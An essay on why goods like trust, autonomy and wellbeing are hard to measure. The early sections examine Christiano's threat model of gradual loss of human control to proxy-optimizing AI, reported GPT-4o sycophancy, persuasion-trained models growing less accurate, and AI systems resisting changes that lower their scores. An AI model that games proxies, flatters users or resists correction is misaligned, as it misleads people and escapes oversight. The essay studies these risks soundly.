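# Why some social goods are hard to measure, and which of the difficulties AI could remove

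## The argument that measurable goals will crowd out the rest

Governments, companies and schools use numbers to guide their decisions. Police forces count reported crimes, schools compare test scores, and statistical offices ask people how satisfied they are with their lives. But some of the things people value most are hard to measure well, including trust between strangers, healthy institutions, real understanding, personal autonomy and wellbeing over a whole life. Social scientists have long struggled with this problem. It became part of the debate about artificial intelligence because machine learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, works by raising a measured score. A society that gets very good at raising scores may harm the things it cannot score.

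The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known statement of that worry in *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong. Part I describes a slow loss of control during which people really get richer for a while and may never agree that anything has gone wrong. Christiano thought the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a malicious system takes its creators by surprise, was probably wrong.

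A *proxy* is a quantity people measure in place of a good they do not measure directly. The *gap* is the difference between what the proxy indicates and the actual state of the good. *Correction* means changing the proxy, or changing what earns a reward, after someone notices a gap. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the good once people make it a target.

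CompStat, a system American police departments use to track crime and police activity, is an everyday example. Its figures feed into officers' promotion and pay. Reported crime is the proxy, and safety from crime is the good. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020), a commentary on Christiano's post, reports that cities at first became much safer, but pressure to keep the figure falling led officers to under-report and misreport crimes. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80 per cent, while officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 per cent. That difference is the gap between the proxy and the good. (Clarke took these numbers from a podcast, so they are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.) The tampering eventually came to light, and correction can start once that happens.

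### Four premises

Christiano begins with the example of trying to get a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice. A persuader can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. There is no comparable method for helping Bob figure out whether a vote for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded.

1. Trial and error works on goals that people can measure over short periods. So does building a predictive model and searching for the action with the best predicted result. Other goals call for someone who understands what they are doing and why it will turn out well.
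2. Machine learning widens the advantage of measurable goals, because it lets people try a huge number of strategies and search enormous spaces of possible actions. It adds to social and institutional pressures that already favour such goals.
3. People will harness this power by building proxies for what they care about. The proxies will come apart from the goods, and for a while people will cope: they will recognise the problems, improve the proxies and add ad hoc restrictions against manipulation.
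4. As the whole system grows more complex, the repair work itself becomes too hard for human reasoning. People then have to do the repairs by trial and error as well, which means steering them by some further easily measured objective.

If all four hold, Christiano concludes, optimization towards measurable goals will eventually decide where society goes, and human intentions will not.

Christiano illustrates the distinction with pairs of goals. The sharpest, which he credits to the forum writer Wei Dai, contrasts persuading me with helping me find out what is true. Others contrast improving my reported life satisfaction with helping me live a good life, reducing reported crime with preventing crime, the feeling of certainty with real knowledge, and wealth on paper with effective control over resources. Under ordinary conditions, the first goal in each pair is a passable proxy for the second.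 People who say they are satisfied, for example, are generally doing better than people who say they are not. The proxy fails when someone finds a way to achieve the first goal that is easier than achieving the second, and a very wide search is a good way to find one. In Christiano's sketch, the police reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their failures and suppressing the complaints.

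The sketch describes what happens if researchers fail to solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. Christiano wrote in the comments that his median expectation was that they would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe.

The first two premises have held up well. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes as a rule of thumb that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, likewise calls verifiability the most predictive feature, because it determines how far a system can practise (quoted in Willison 2025). A system that learns from its own attempts needs many of them, each scored, so a score that takes ten years to arrive is of little use.

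*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes close to directly testing the pair about persuasion. In its experiments, 19 language models argued for set positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement before and after. One of the team's methods was a small-scale version of the first premise. They trained a second model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and used the one with the highest prediction. On open-source models this added 2.3 percentage points of persuasion. It raised a small model from about 6 points to about 9, level with a much larger commercial one, though the gain on the leading commercial models was well under a point. The team then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.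 The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate.

That is the divergence Christiano predicted, although the researchers could see it. Accuracy is measurable too, at some expense, but this training method had not rewarded it. A developer who cared could add it to the score. It is much harder to check whether an accurate conversation also leaves a person better able to judge the next question alone.

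### The hopeful reply

Up to the third premise, the argument is a familiar complaint about targets, which people have lived with for a long time. Tobias Baumann, commenting on the post, pointed out that human organisations already chase what is easy to measure, and added that a generally intelligent system should be able to pursue hard-to-measure goals too. Christiano granted that AI need not be biased towards easy measures. He was describing what he thought most likely to go wrong with methods that try many things and do more of what works.

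In the hopeful view, a proxy never has to be right, as long as people notice in time when it goes wrong. They revise it each time a gap opens between the measure and the good, which keeps the gap tolerable. On this view, Goodhart's law means that measures need continual revision, and the only dangerous gap is one that nobody can see, because it can grow without anyone trying to close it.

Rohin Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has defended a version of this for years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), he gave an extremely rough estimate of a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimizing against people, even without extra effort from those who work on long-term risks. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, attributes that estimate largely to his belief that development will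 be gradual and that researchers "will correct safety issues that come up". The estimate concerns extinction, while Part I describes something milder and slower. When the interviewers asked about failures that nobody recognises, Shah replied that he would be surprised if a deceptive system had given no earlier sign of deception. But he allowed for another route, much like Part I, in which people slowly cede power to systems that do things better, until the systems run the entire economy and people have little say, all without deception.

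A case from 2025 shows that a company can correct a mistake with little help from its measures. In April of that year OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company relied on the numbers and went ahead. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday. It thinks that the ratings probably contributed, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own.

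This case is close to ideal for the hopeful side, because the gap between the proxy and the goal was found and corrected within days. But the fault was large enough to show up over a weekend. An update that, over five years, made people slightly less willing to hear disagreement could have passed the same tests, and a weekend of monitoring would not have exposed it.

Repeated correction may even help to produce gaps of that kind. Another commenter on Christiano's post, Donald Hobson, imagined a system designed to reduce crime. It makes the crime report forms longer, reported crime falls, and people quickly realise why and patch the system. Hobson found this reassuring, since the system would need many such patches before it found a method that humans would not notice. But each patch removes a trick that people can see, while the search for a better score goes on. After enough rounds, whatever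 still raises the score is either real crime prevention or a trick that nobody has spotted.

Clarke lists five reasons why people who notice the problem might still fail to take back control from systems that optimize proxies. First, anyone who holds back loses ground to competitors. Second, those who profit from the systems lobby regulators. Third, people can honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong when every indicator is rising. Fourth, people lose skills as society comes to depend on the systems. Fifth, the systems themselves may eventually work against changes that would lower their scores. The first three are familiar from climate change, where action lagged even though scientists had reached agreement by the 1990s. Shah, commenting on Clarke's post, thought the last two were the main reasons to expect permanent loss of control. Christiano argued similarly on the podcast AXRP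 (2021) that people eventually cannot roll the changes back, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, by which he meant mostly AI systems, does not want them to.

The hopeful reply therefore holds only if people see the gap while they can still act. Clarke doubts that they will, because machine-learning systems are harder to interpret than human institutions, which are at least somewhat open to inspection. Shah replies that researchers can look inside an artificial network far more easily than inside a brain, and that if AI replaces individual workers, an institution may stay about as easy to understand as before. He concedes that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be harder to understand.

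In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, Shah still expected to see problems before they arrived. He also said that if AI progress sped up sharply, technical safety research would largely keep pace but governance would not. That concession matters here because repairing crime statistics, company law or legislation is mostly governance.

### Three objections to Part I

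The LessWrong user Grue_Slinky raised three objections to Part I in *Critiquing “What failure looks like”*, but didn't claim that any of them was decisive. Shah answered all three in the comments.

The first objection appeals to history. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical method for solving linear optimization problems, and he later used it to plan his own meals. The first diet it produced included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he settled for a common-sense diet. In Grue_Slinky's view, people generally try new methods on everything, find out where they fail and stop using them there. This exploring rarely does large-scale harm, on this view, and decades of computing have not made people forget about love or justice.

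Shah replied that Part I applies only once AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, which he put at more than 90 per cent, and that there is little historical evidence about such a case. A second commenter noted that Dantzig's program only made recommendations, which he could ignore, whereas later systems act on the world before anyone has reviewed the plan. Dantzig could also see without measuring anything that 500 gallons of vinegar was wrong, but Wei observes that it would take years to verify whether a diet such as "Eat only bison and broccoli" benefits a general population. Dantzig's story shows that people correct absurd answers, but not whether they would correct plausible ones that are wrong.

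Grue_Slinky's second objection was that machine learning was already in wide use by the end of the 2010s and that nothing like Part I seemed to be unfolding. Shah answered that AI still had a very minor economic impact, and that the concern over biased algorithms was itself evidence, since nobody can measure the "fairness" of a classifier. This is his weakest answer, and a year later, under Clarke's post, he questioned a similar example, asking whether people would really, on reflection, prefer more crime, higher costs and only human bias to less crime, lower costs and a biased algorithm. The persuasion experiments and the GPT-4o update are better evidence than he had in 2019, but in both cases somebody noticed the gap between the measure and the goal. The gaps that would support Christiano's claim are those nobody notices, so they are by definition missing from the record. This makes the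 absence of evidence less reassuring than it sounds, and it also makes his claim hard to refute.

The last objection is that there is no reason to single out ease of measurement, since deep learning was also weak at causal reasoning and at problems with little data. A country's GDP, for instance, is easy to measure but yields at most a few hundred data points, far too few to train on. One could tell a worrying story about each of these weaknesses. Shah expected deep learning to overcome the others eventually. He thought it would probably also learn to do what people mean rather than what they measure, but this seemed to him the hurdle most likely to remain. Wei and Karpathy's current emphasis on verifiability suggests that he was right to single it out.

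Grue_Slinky also complained that ease of measurement does not look like a natural category, which Shah did not address. Wei's rule supports this complaint. He divides verifiability into five properties, including that everyone agrees what a good solution is, that checking takes seconds, and that the check tracks quality with little noise. A goal that lacks any one of these can count as hard to measure. Checking whether the bison diet works is slow, but a patient researcher with enough money could still find out. Two people who disagree about what a good life consists of could know all the same facts about somebody's life and still not settle how well it went.

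Christiano's argument doesn't distinguish between such cases, and neither does much of the hopeful reply. If better instruments, longer studies or AI itself can reveal most gaps, people can keep correcting them, and the fourth premise fails for most of what they care about. But people can't begin to correct any gaps that would stay hidden even from an observer with all the data there is. The dispute therefore depends on which of the several difficulties grouped under "hard to measure" people can overcome, and for which goods.

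## Four reasons a good resists measurement

Science cannot answer some questions that sound scientific. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), called these questions trans-scientific and gave three reasons for them. A direct answer may be too expensive to get, as with the harm done by a very low dose of radiation. The subject may vary too much, as with the behaviour of one person. Or the question may really be about what is valuable, which no experiment can show.

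Weinberg's reasons cover much of what people mean when they call a social good hard to measure, but a slightly different list of four fits the goods discussed here better: delay, diffuseness, counterfactuality and contestedness. Most real goods have several of these difficulties at once, so the definitions are easier to grasp from simple cases that have only one.

*Delay* means that the effect on a good appears long after the decision that caused it. Suppose a company promises its workers a fixed pension from 2060, sets aside too little, and keeps the money in bonds with a fixed return. No worker will miss a payment for more than thirty years, but it is already clear who will lose and roughly how much, and nobody disputes that an unpaid pension is a loss. An actuary can calculate the shortfall today by comparing the fund with the written promise, without having to imagine how events might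 have gone differently.

*Diffuseness* means that the effect is spread so thinly over people or places that it can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. For example, a trace pollutant might set off fatal heart attacks within hours and raise each person's yearly risk of death by one in a million. In a country of 50 million people, it would kill 50 a year. If heart attacks already kill 100,000 people there each year, chance alone will typically move that total up or down by about 300, so the extra 50 would go unnoticed. The deaths are immediate and everyone agrees they are bad, so only their diffuseness makes them hard to detect. A large enough comparison of exposed and unexposed people would reveal them, but the number of subjects needed can be absurdly large. Weinberg calculated that directly testing one low dose of radiation would take about eight billion mice.

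*Counterfactuality* means that the good is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise, and nobody ever observes the latter. Every claim about cause and effect involves such a difference, but for the pollutant, people who never breathed it can serve as a comparison. The difficulty becomes serious when no comparison is available. Suppose two governments on the brink of war accept a mediator's proposal, and their troops go home within a week. The peace is immediate, visible and welcome to nearly everyone, but the mediator's achievement depends on whether the armies would have fought without her. Weinberg's example was the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy had to estimate what one man, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, would do, whereas social scientists can at best predict how large classes of people behave on average.

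*Contestedness* means that people who agree on the facts disagree on what counts as having more of the good. Jurors for a painting prize may study the same canvases at length and still disagree, because one cares most about draughtsmanship and another about originality. If a juror changes her vote on learning that a picture is a copy, that part of the dispute was about facts. Contestedness is the disagreement that would remain if everyone knew all the relevant facts.

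### Would complete data settle the question?

Harvey Brooks, a physicist at Harvard, found Weinberg's idea useful but thought it mixed two kinds of question. In his letter to the editor, also titled *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he separated questions that are "inherently unanswerable" by the institutions of science from those that scientists cannot answer with current knowledge.

The two kinds call for different responses. Weinberg wanted scientists to settle whatever they could, opposing experts to argue the remaining factual questions before a board, and politicians to decide questions of value. He applied this to the supersonic airliners of his day. In his view, scientists had already shown that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. The effect of engine exhaust on the ozone layer was still partly open and suited a hearing, while whether to build the aircraft was a political decision.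 This is a sensible way to reach a decision this year, but a question that goes to a hearing only because data are missing can go back to the scientists once better instruments exist. Weinberg supposed that a similar change had already happened in social science, where many problems had needed more calculation than the available staff could do before there were computers.

To tell the two kinds of difficulty apart, we can ask whether an observer with all existing data would have the answer. If she would, the difficulty is *practical*, meaning that more data, computation or skill could remove it without changing the good or settling a value dispute. If not, it is *built-in*. Existing data must include any that somebody could pay to collect. Otherwise the radiation question would seem built-in just because nobody has paid for the mice needed to answer it.

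By this test, diffuseness is generally a practical difficulty. Contestedness is built in, because the jurors already have all the data and still disagree. Counterfactuality is also built in, because a war that never happened leaves no records, although both governments' archives could greatly improve a guess about it. For delay, the answer depends on the date of the test. An observer in 2026 may be unable to say what a decision will have done by 2060. Waiting until 2060 removes that obstacle, but often too late to help the people who had to decide.

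Missing records can turn a practical difficulty into a built-in one. Edge's *The Unknown and The Unknowable* notes that a scientific question may be unanswerable because too little data has survived, a common problem in archaeology and history. Suppose nobody asked the residents of a town in 1950 whether they trusted their neighbours. A clerk with a questionnaire could have found out in a week, but today perhaps no observer could. That risk is a good reason to record things before anyone knows what the records are for. The same essay points out that nobody can prove a scientific question unanswerable, because such proofs exist only in mathematics. Calling a difficulty built-in is therefore a judgement that a clever method may overturn.

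### Wilson's four kinds of agency and Ouchi's table

People who study organisations met these problems from the manager's side. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in his 1989 book *Bureaucracy*, sorted the work of public agencies by two questions. Can anyone observe the work itself, which he called outputs? And can anyone observe its effects on society, which he called outcomes? Tavich (2017), in *New Zealand Productivity Commission Internship*, applied the scheme to that country's Ministry of Social Development and found all four kinds of work inside one ministry:

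- Paying income support to older people is *production*. Officials can observe both the payments and whether the recipients stay independent.
- Policy advice is *procedural*. The advice visibly reaches the minister, but its effects are uncertain.
- Helping people into employment is *craft*. Managers can see clients moving off benefits, but the officials' work involves so much discretion that it is hard to prescribe or observe.
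- Care and protection, the job of social workers, is *coping*, because neither the work nor its effects are easy to observe.

Wilson also wrote that superiors judge people on procedure when results are unclear. In a passage quoted in Underbelly's *Wilson on Bureaucracy* (2013), he observed that police administrators rarely lost their jobs because crime had risen, but could easily lose them if officers beat a prisoner or failed to answer a call. Similarly, school heads were safe when reading scores fell but in trouble when a textbook upset parents. CompStat later reversed this for the police by tying careers to crime figures.

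Wilson advised using his scheme "with caution". Its weakness is that it groups together outcomes that are hard to observe for quite different reasons. Tavich mentions outcomes that take years to appear, and outcomes that nobody can credit to one organisation because several contributed. Waiting helps only with the former. The scheme also leaves out disputes about what the work is for. Wilson treated goals separately, and *What Government Agencies Do and Why They Do It* lists among the constraints on public agencies that they must serve goals they did not choose. The boundaries between the four kinds are also loose. Preventing fraud, for example, is part of paying income support, but it takes far more discretion than sending out the money.

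Ten years before Wilson's book, the management scholar William Ouchi (1979) asked in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* whether an organisation can measure its output and whether it understands the process that produces it. The process in a tin-can factory is well understood, so a supervisor who sees every machine running properly knows that good cans are coming out without looking at one. Nobody can write down rules for being a good fashion buyer, but a boutique owner can count what each buyer's dresses earn. The Apollo moon programme could measure its output and understood its process, and because a single failure would have been so serious, its managers had hundreds of controllers monitor every step. A corporate research laboratory can do neither, because no set of rules leads to a breakthrough and an obscure discovery may take ten to fifty years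 to show its worth.

Wilson's scheme leaves out Ouchi's question about how well people understand the process. That question explains why the pension shortfall is much easier to deal with than the laboratory, although both take decades to play out. People can calculate how today's fund compares with the payments due in 2060, but nobody can calculate a future product from this year's experiments. Delay is therefore a much smaller obstacle when people understand what happens between the decision and the result.

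For the laboratory, Ouchi recommends *clan* control, which means choosing people whose long training has taught them the right values and then leaving them largely alone. Hospitals rely on something similar, he argues, because teamwork makes it nearly impossible to evaluate one person's contribution. Here too a single category covers separate difficulties, since the laboratory's problem is mainly delay and the hospital's is working out who caused what. Clan control also requires members to share a broad range of values, so it is little help when people disagree about what the good is. Ouchi warns that, without strong commitment from its members, a clan can drift a long way off course before anyone corrects it.

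### Construct validity and reactivity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. A measure can lack it even when the good is fairly easy to observe. Wilson (1993), in *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, describes a very good inner-city high school that sends few students to Princeton but many to jobs at Lockheed or the Bank of America. Anyone who judges the school by how many students it sends to elite universities will underrate it. Students may get the jobs a year or two after leaving, and no routine report records them, but a follow-up survey would largely solve the problem.

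The police are harder to judge. Wilson thought the search for city-wide measures of their performance was bound to fail, because robberies may fall for reasons that have little to do with the police. Departments therefore tend to rely instead on response times and arrest rates, which measure police activity and may be unrelated to public order. Birkland notes in *Decision Making Policy Analysis* that universities have a similar problem, since it is easy to count graduates but much harder to find out whether they are ready for work.

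Wilson suggested starting with single neighbourhoods. The police would pay a resident to count drug dealers and sleeping vagrants at set times, and would survey households by telephone. They would then try a remedy and repeat both the count and the survey. Wilson expected that these figures would sometimes improve while the city's crime rate got worse. The figures come much closer than the crime rate to what residents mean by a safe neighbourhood, so they have higher construct validity. The problem of counterfactuality remains, because the neighbourhood might have improved without the remedy.

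Checking whether a measure is valid requires comparing it with other evidence of the good. Delay postpones that comparison, diffuseness obscures it with noise, and counterfactuality makes one side of it unobservable. When the good is contested, people disagree about what the measure should match.

*Reactivity* means that people or institutions change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. Ouchi held that measuring employees always affects them somehow, and that they generally resent measurement more when it is more obvious. Close monitoring tends to produce grudging compliance, which then requires even closer monitoring. Goodhart's law concerns only harmful reactions, but some are harmless, as when a man who weighs himself every morning starts to eat less.

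Reactivity comes from the people being measured rather than from the good itself, so it can add to any of the four difficulties once money or reputation depends on the result. If the pension fund held shares instead of bonds, its managers could assume a higher return, and the reported shortfall would disappear. A factory manager who knows the inspection dates can cut emissions on those days. A mediator who earns a bonus for each averted war has a reason to exaggerate the risk of war, and painters soon learn what last year's jury liked and can paint to suit it. The original difficulty often makes such behaviour safer, because nobody can promptly check the flattering result against the good itself.

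People don't react to an observer they don't know about, so by the earlier test reactivity is a practical difficulty. But people can usually work out what earns a reward, and monitoring them secretly would be at odds with protecting their trust or autonomy.

### A hypothesis about the five goods

The table below applies the definitions to trust, institutional health, understanding, autonomy and long-run wellbeing. "High" means the difficulty would probably cause a careful, well-funded attempt to measure the good today to fail. "Some" means it would make the result less clear, and "low" means researchers could work around it.

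Each rating is a hypothesis that evidence could overturn. For example, if a short test reliably predicted what students could still do ten years later, delay would be less of an obstacle to measuring understanding. If people with opposed politics ranked the same courts in the same order, institutional health would look less contested. The table has no column for reactivity because it can affect every good listed.

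| Good | Delay | Diffuseness | Counterfactuality | Contestedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Some: it can build up or wear away over years | High: it consists of countless small dealings between people | Some: a change may have many causes at once | Some: people differ on how much trust is wise |
| Institutional health | High: a weakened institution may work normally until a crisis | Some: small failures occur in many offices | High: much of its value lies in abuses that never happen | High: people differ on what institutions are for |
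| Understanding | Some: it shows when a person meets a new problem | Low: an examiner can test one person at a time | Low: other students can serve as a comparison | Some: people differ on what a student should grasp |
| Autonomy | Some: habits of dependence form slowly | Some: each influence may be slight | High: it depends on what a person would have chosen without the influence | High: people differ on which influences are legitimate |
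| Long-run wellbeing | High: the result takes most of a lifetime to appear | Some: many small causes add up | High: nobody lives the same life twice | High: people differ on what makes a life go well |

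## Delay: effects that arrive after the decision

Doctors who test a cancer drug want to know whether patients live longer, but a trial may need years to show it, so they often measure whether tumours shrink instead. An early outcome used to predict a later one is called a *surrogate*. Governments depend on surrogates too. A ministry that cuts class sizes hopes the children will have better working lives, but it has to judge the policy by their test scores.

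The underfunded pension described earlier needs no surrogate, because an actuary can calculate the shortfall directly. No formula converts a ten-year-old's test score into an adult salary, but statisticians can estimate the salary from the records of people who are already adults, which show how childhood scores and later salaries were related in the past.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

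Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, explain how to do this with two sets of data. One is an experiment that has run for only a short time. Researchers know who received the treatment and how everyone did early on, but the late outcome is still in the future. The other is a set of older records on different people, which contains early and late outcomes but usually nothing about who received the treatment. Let W stand for the treatment, S for the early outcomes, Y for the late outcome, and X for background facts such as age and schooling. The method then has three steps:

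1. In the older records, estimate the average late outcome for people with given early outcomes and background. In symbols this is E[Y | S, X], the expected value of Y given S and X.
2. Use that estimate to predict the late outcome of each person in the experiment. The prediction is the person's *surrogate index*.
3. Subtract the average prediction in the control group from the average prediction in the treated group.

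Suppose a town gives reading lessons to a randomly chosen half of its eight-year-olds and wants to know whether the lessons will help them finish secondary school. At age ten, 70 per cent of the children who had lessons pass a reading test, against 50 per cent of the others. Among older children in the region, 90 per cent of those who passed at ten finished school, as did 60 per cent of those who failed. The predicted completion rate is therefore 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 = 81 per cent for the children who had lessons and 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 = 75 per cent for the others. This gives the town an estimated effect of 6 percentage points eight years before the children turn 18.

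The estimate depends on random assignment, or a good substitute for it, and on two further assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the early outcomes, or formally, W ⊥ Y | S, X. Once we know a child's test result and background, knowing whether she had the lessons doesn't help us predict whether she will finish school. *Comparability* means that early outcomes predict the late outcome in the same way in both sets of data. If P records which set a person belongs to, the condition is P ⊥ Y | S, X.

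Either assumption can fail. The lessons may replace football and make some children dislike school, which lowers the treated group's chance of finishing by 4 points whatever their test result. The true effect is then 2 points, but the estimate is still 6. Or the region may have started helping weak readers, so that 80 per cent of those who fail the test now finish school. Passing then adds only 10 points to a child's chance of finishing, and the true effect is again 2 points.

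The formal condition is also stricter than the phrase "only through" suggests. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) points out that surrogacy can fail even if the treatment has no other route to the late outcome, because an unrecorded factor may influence both S and Y. For instance, motivated children may pass the reading test without lessons, while less motivated children pass only with them. Among children who passed, those who had lessons would then be less motivated on average, and less likely to finish school.

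Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, offer a way to correct for hidden causes of this kind, using other measures that partly reflect them, such as tests people took before a training course. But their method must still assume that the treatment affects the late outcome only through the surrogates. The data can't reveal any other route, because the treatment and the late outcome never appear together in the data.

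### Tests against outcomes that did arrive

Researchers can check the method by hiding a late outcome they already have and trying to predict it. Athey and colleagues did this with a randomised trial from the late 1980s of GAIN, a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside county, where staff urged people to take any job they could find, the trial had 4,405 people in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The team set those later results aside and tried to predict them using the records of 13,725 people in three other counties.

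With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the surrogate index gave an estimated effect of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gives a higher estimate, 11.7 points, because the programme's effect was large at first and then shrank.

The team could tell that six quarters of data were enough only because it had all nine years to compare them with. The estimate was 1.1 points with one quarter of data and 4.2 with three. Comparability failed a statistical test at six quarters, although the discrepancy was only about 1 percentage point. Much of the estimate's precision also comes from the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same six quarters of data would be consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a shared library of surrogates that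 have matched long-term results, so that evaluators of the next job programme can use six quarters of data on the basis of this one's results.

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, ran a similar check on nine randomised trials in development economics. The trials ranged in length from a five-year study of cash grants in Sri Lanka to a twenty-year study of deworming in Kenya. On average, the surrogate index underestimated positive long-term effects by 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a measure of how much people differ from one another). An error of that size would halve the estimated benefit of a programme with a true effect of 0.1. However, the estimates were more precise than those based on the real long-term outcomes, with standard errors about half the size, because a prediction leaves out much of the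 random variation in people's later lives.

Bernard and colleagues think that missing surrogates explain part of the error, and suggest treating the estimate as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That is safe only if the estimate is never too high, and *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes how it can be. People in the older records may have received further investments after their early outcomes. The index then wrongly attributes the effects of those investments to the early outcomes, which makes a new treatment look better than it is.

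### What online platforms have learned

Internet companies face this problem when they run experiments. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Large platforms run at least 10,000 experiments a year, typically for between three days and three months, but they want to know how a change will affect the business over a quarter or a year.

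The participants largely agreed that effects rarely switch between helpful and harmful over time. Netflix researchers reviewed 200 experiments and found that two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months in 95 per cent of them. Microsoft found no experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

The exceptions are concentrated in a few areas, including content quality. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook ran roughly the reverse experiment, ranking posts for a random group of users with fewer of its usual quality measures, such as those against clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about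 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites an internal Facebook document for the one-month figure and a book for the two-year result, so the Facebook evidence is weaker than a published study would be.

The Netflix result is good news for anyone who has to decide quickly, but its "long term" was only two months. Companies also tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long experiments on record are not a representative sample. These studies mostly measure engagement and retention, meaning how much people use a service and whether they come back. People can keep returning to a service that does them no good, so even a perfect forecast of retention would not show how well users' lives were going. Cunningham and colleagues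 also report that changes in ranking seldom affect users' wellbeing or satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect.

### Early gains that fade

Childhood programmes are a harder test because the wait is much longer and the late outcomes differ in kind from the early ones. In Project STAR, which began in 1985, researchers in Tennessee randomly assigned more than 11,000 young pupils to small or ordinary classes. The economist Raj Chetty and colleagues later linked the pupils to tax records. Children from better kindergarten classrooms, judged by how well their classmates scored, had an early advantage in tests that faded in later grades, but they earned more as adults. The team also found that small classes alone raised college attendance but had no clear effect on earnings. Athey and colleagues cite this research when they warn that class size may affect earnings through skills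 that standardised tests do not fully capture.

The Perry Preschool Project in Michigan, which started in 1962, found a similar pattern in a much smaller group of 123 poor children. The programme raised participants' IQ scores at first, and the advantage disappeared within a few years. But at age 40, those who had attended were earning more and had fewer arrests than the control group. The size of these benefits is uncertain because the study included so few children.

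Tennessee's state pre-kindergarten programme had the opposite result. Researchers followed nearly 3,000 children who had applied to oversubscribed centres, which offered places at random. Those who attended were ahead at the end of the pre-kindergarten year. By sixth grade, the children who had been offered places had lower test scores and more disciplinary problems than those who had not.

A surrogate index built on early test scores could have been wrong about all these programmes. Scores from the middle of primary school would have made Perry look like a failure, while scores at the end of pre-kindergarten would have led researchers to expect lasting gains in Tennessee. Tennessee's sixth-grade results may not settle the matter either, because Perry also looked disappointing while its children were still at school. Better surrogates would probably include behaviour and motivation, but researchers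 learned that these mattered largely by waiting for the children to grow up.

### Choosing actions for their early results

A surrogate index is much less reliable when people or machines look for whatever raises the early outcomes. Nobody designed GAIN to do well on such an index, but suppose the town in the earlier example starts paying tutors for each child who passes the reading test. The tutors drill children on likely questions and 90 per cent pass, but the extra 20 per cent of children who pass read no better than before. The surrogate index for the treated group rises to 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87 per cent, so the predicted effect doubles to 12 points. The true effect is still 6 points, because the children who passed only because of drilling finish school at the old rate of 60 per cent.

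The older records were accurate. In those years, nearly everyone who passed could read, and passing was a good sign of later outcomes. The payment gave tutors a reason to find ways to get children to pass without teaching them to read. Surrogacy then failed, because a pass was a weaker sign of later outcomes for a child with a tutor than for a child without one.

Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks on informative advertisements correlate with purchases, so clicks look like a good surrogate for sales, but clickbait attracts clicks without creating interest in the product. A participant in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe called this "metric gaming". A company might notice that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer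 be a good predictor of activity on day 60.

As with other proxies, a wide search makes this kind of failure likely, because the index predicts the same late benefits for a shortcut that raises only S as for a real improvement. Even without such a shortcut, choosing the actions with the best early results favours those that were merely lucky.

The best evidence against this argument comes from the platforms, which select changes by early results on an enormous scale and whose specialists still report few reversals. But their early and late outcomes are often the same measure taken at two dates, which leaves less room for a shortcut that raises only the early one. Reversals are more common in content quality, where clickbait raises activity now without giving people a reason to return.

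Using several surrogates helps. Athey and colleagues suggest measuring time spent on the seller's website as well as clicks, since clickbait is less likely to raise both. This works less well against a search that is rewarded for raising the whole index, because the search can cover ways of raising every part of it.

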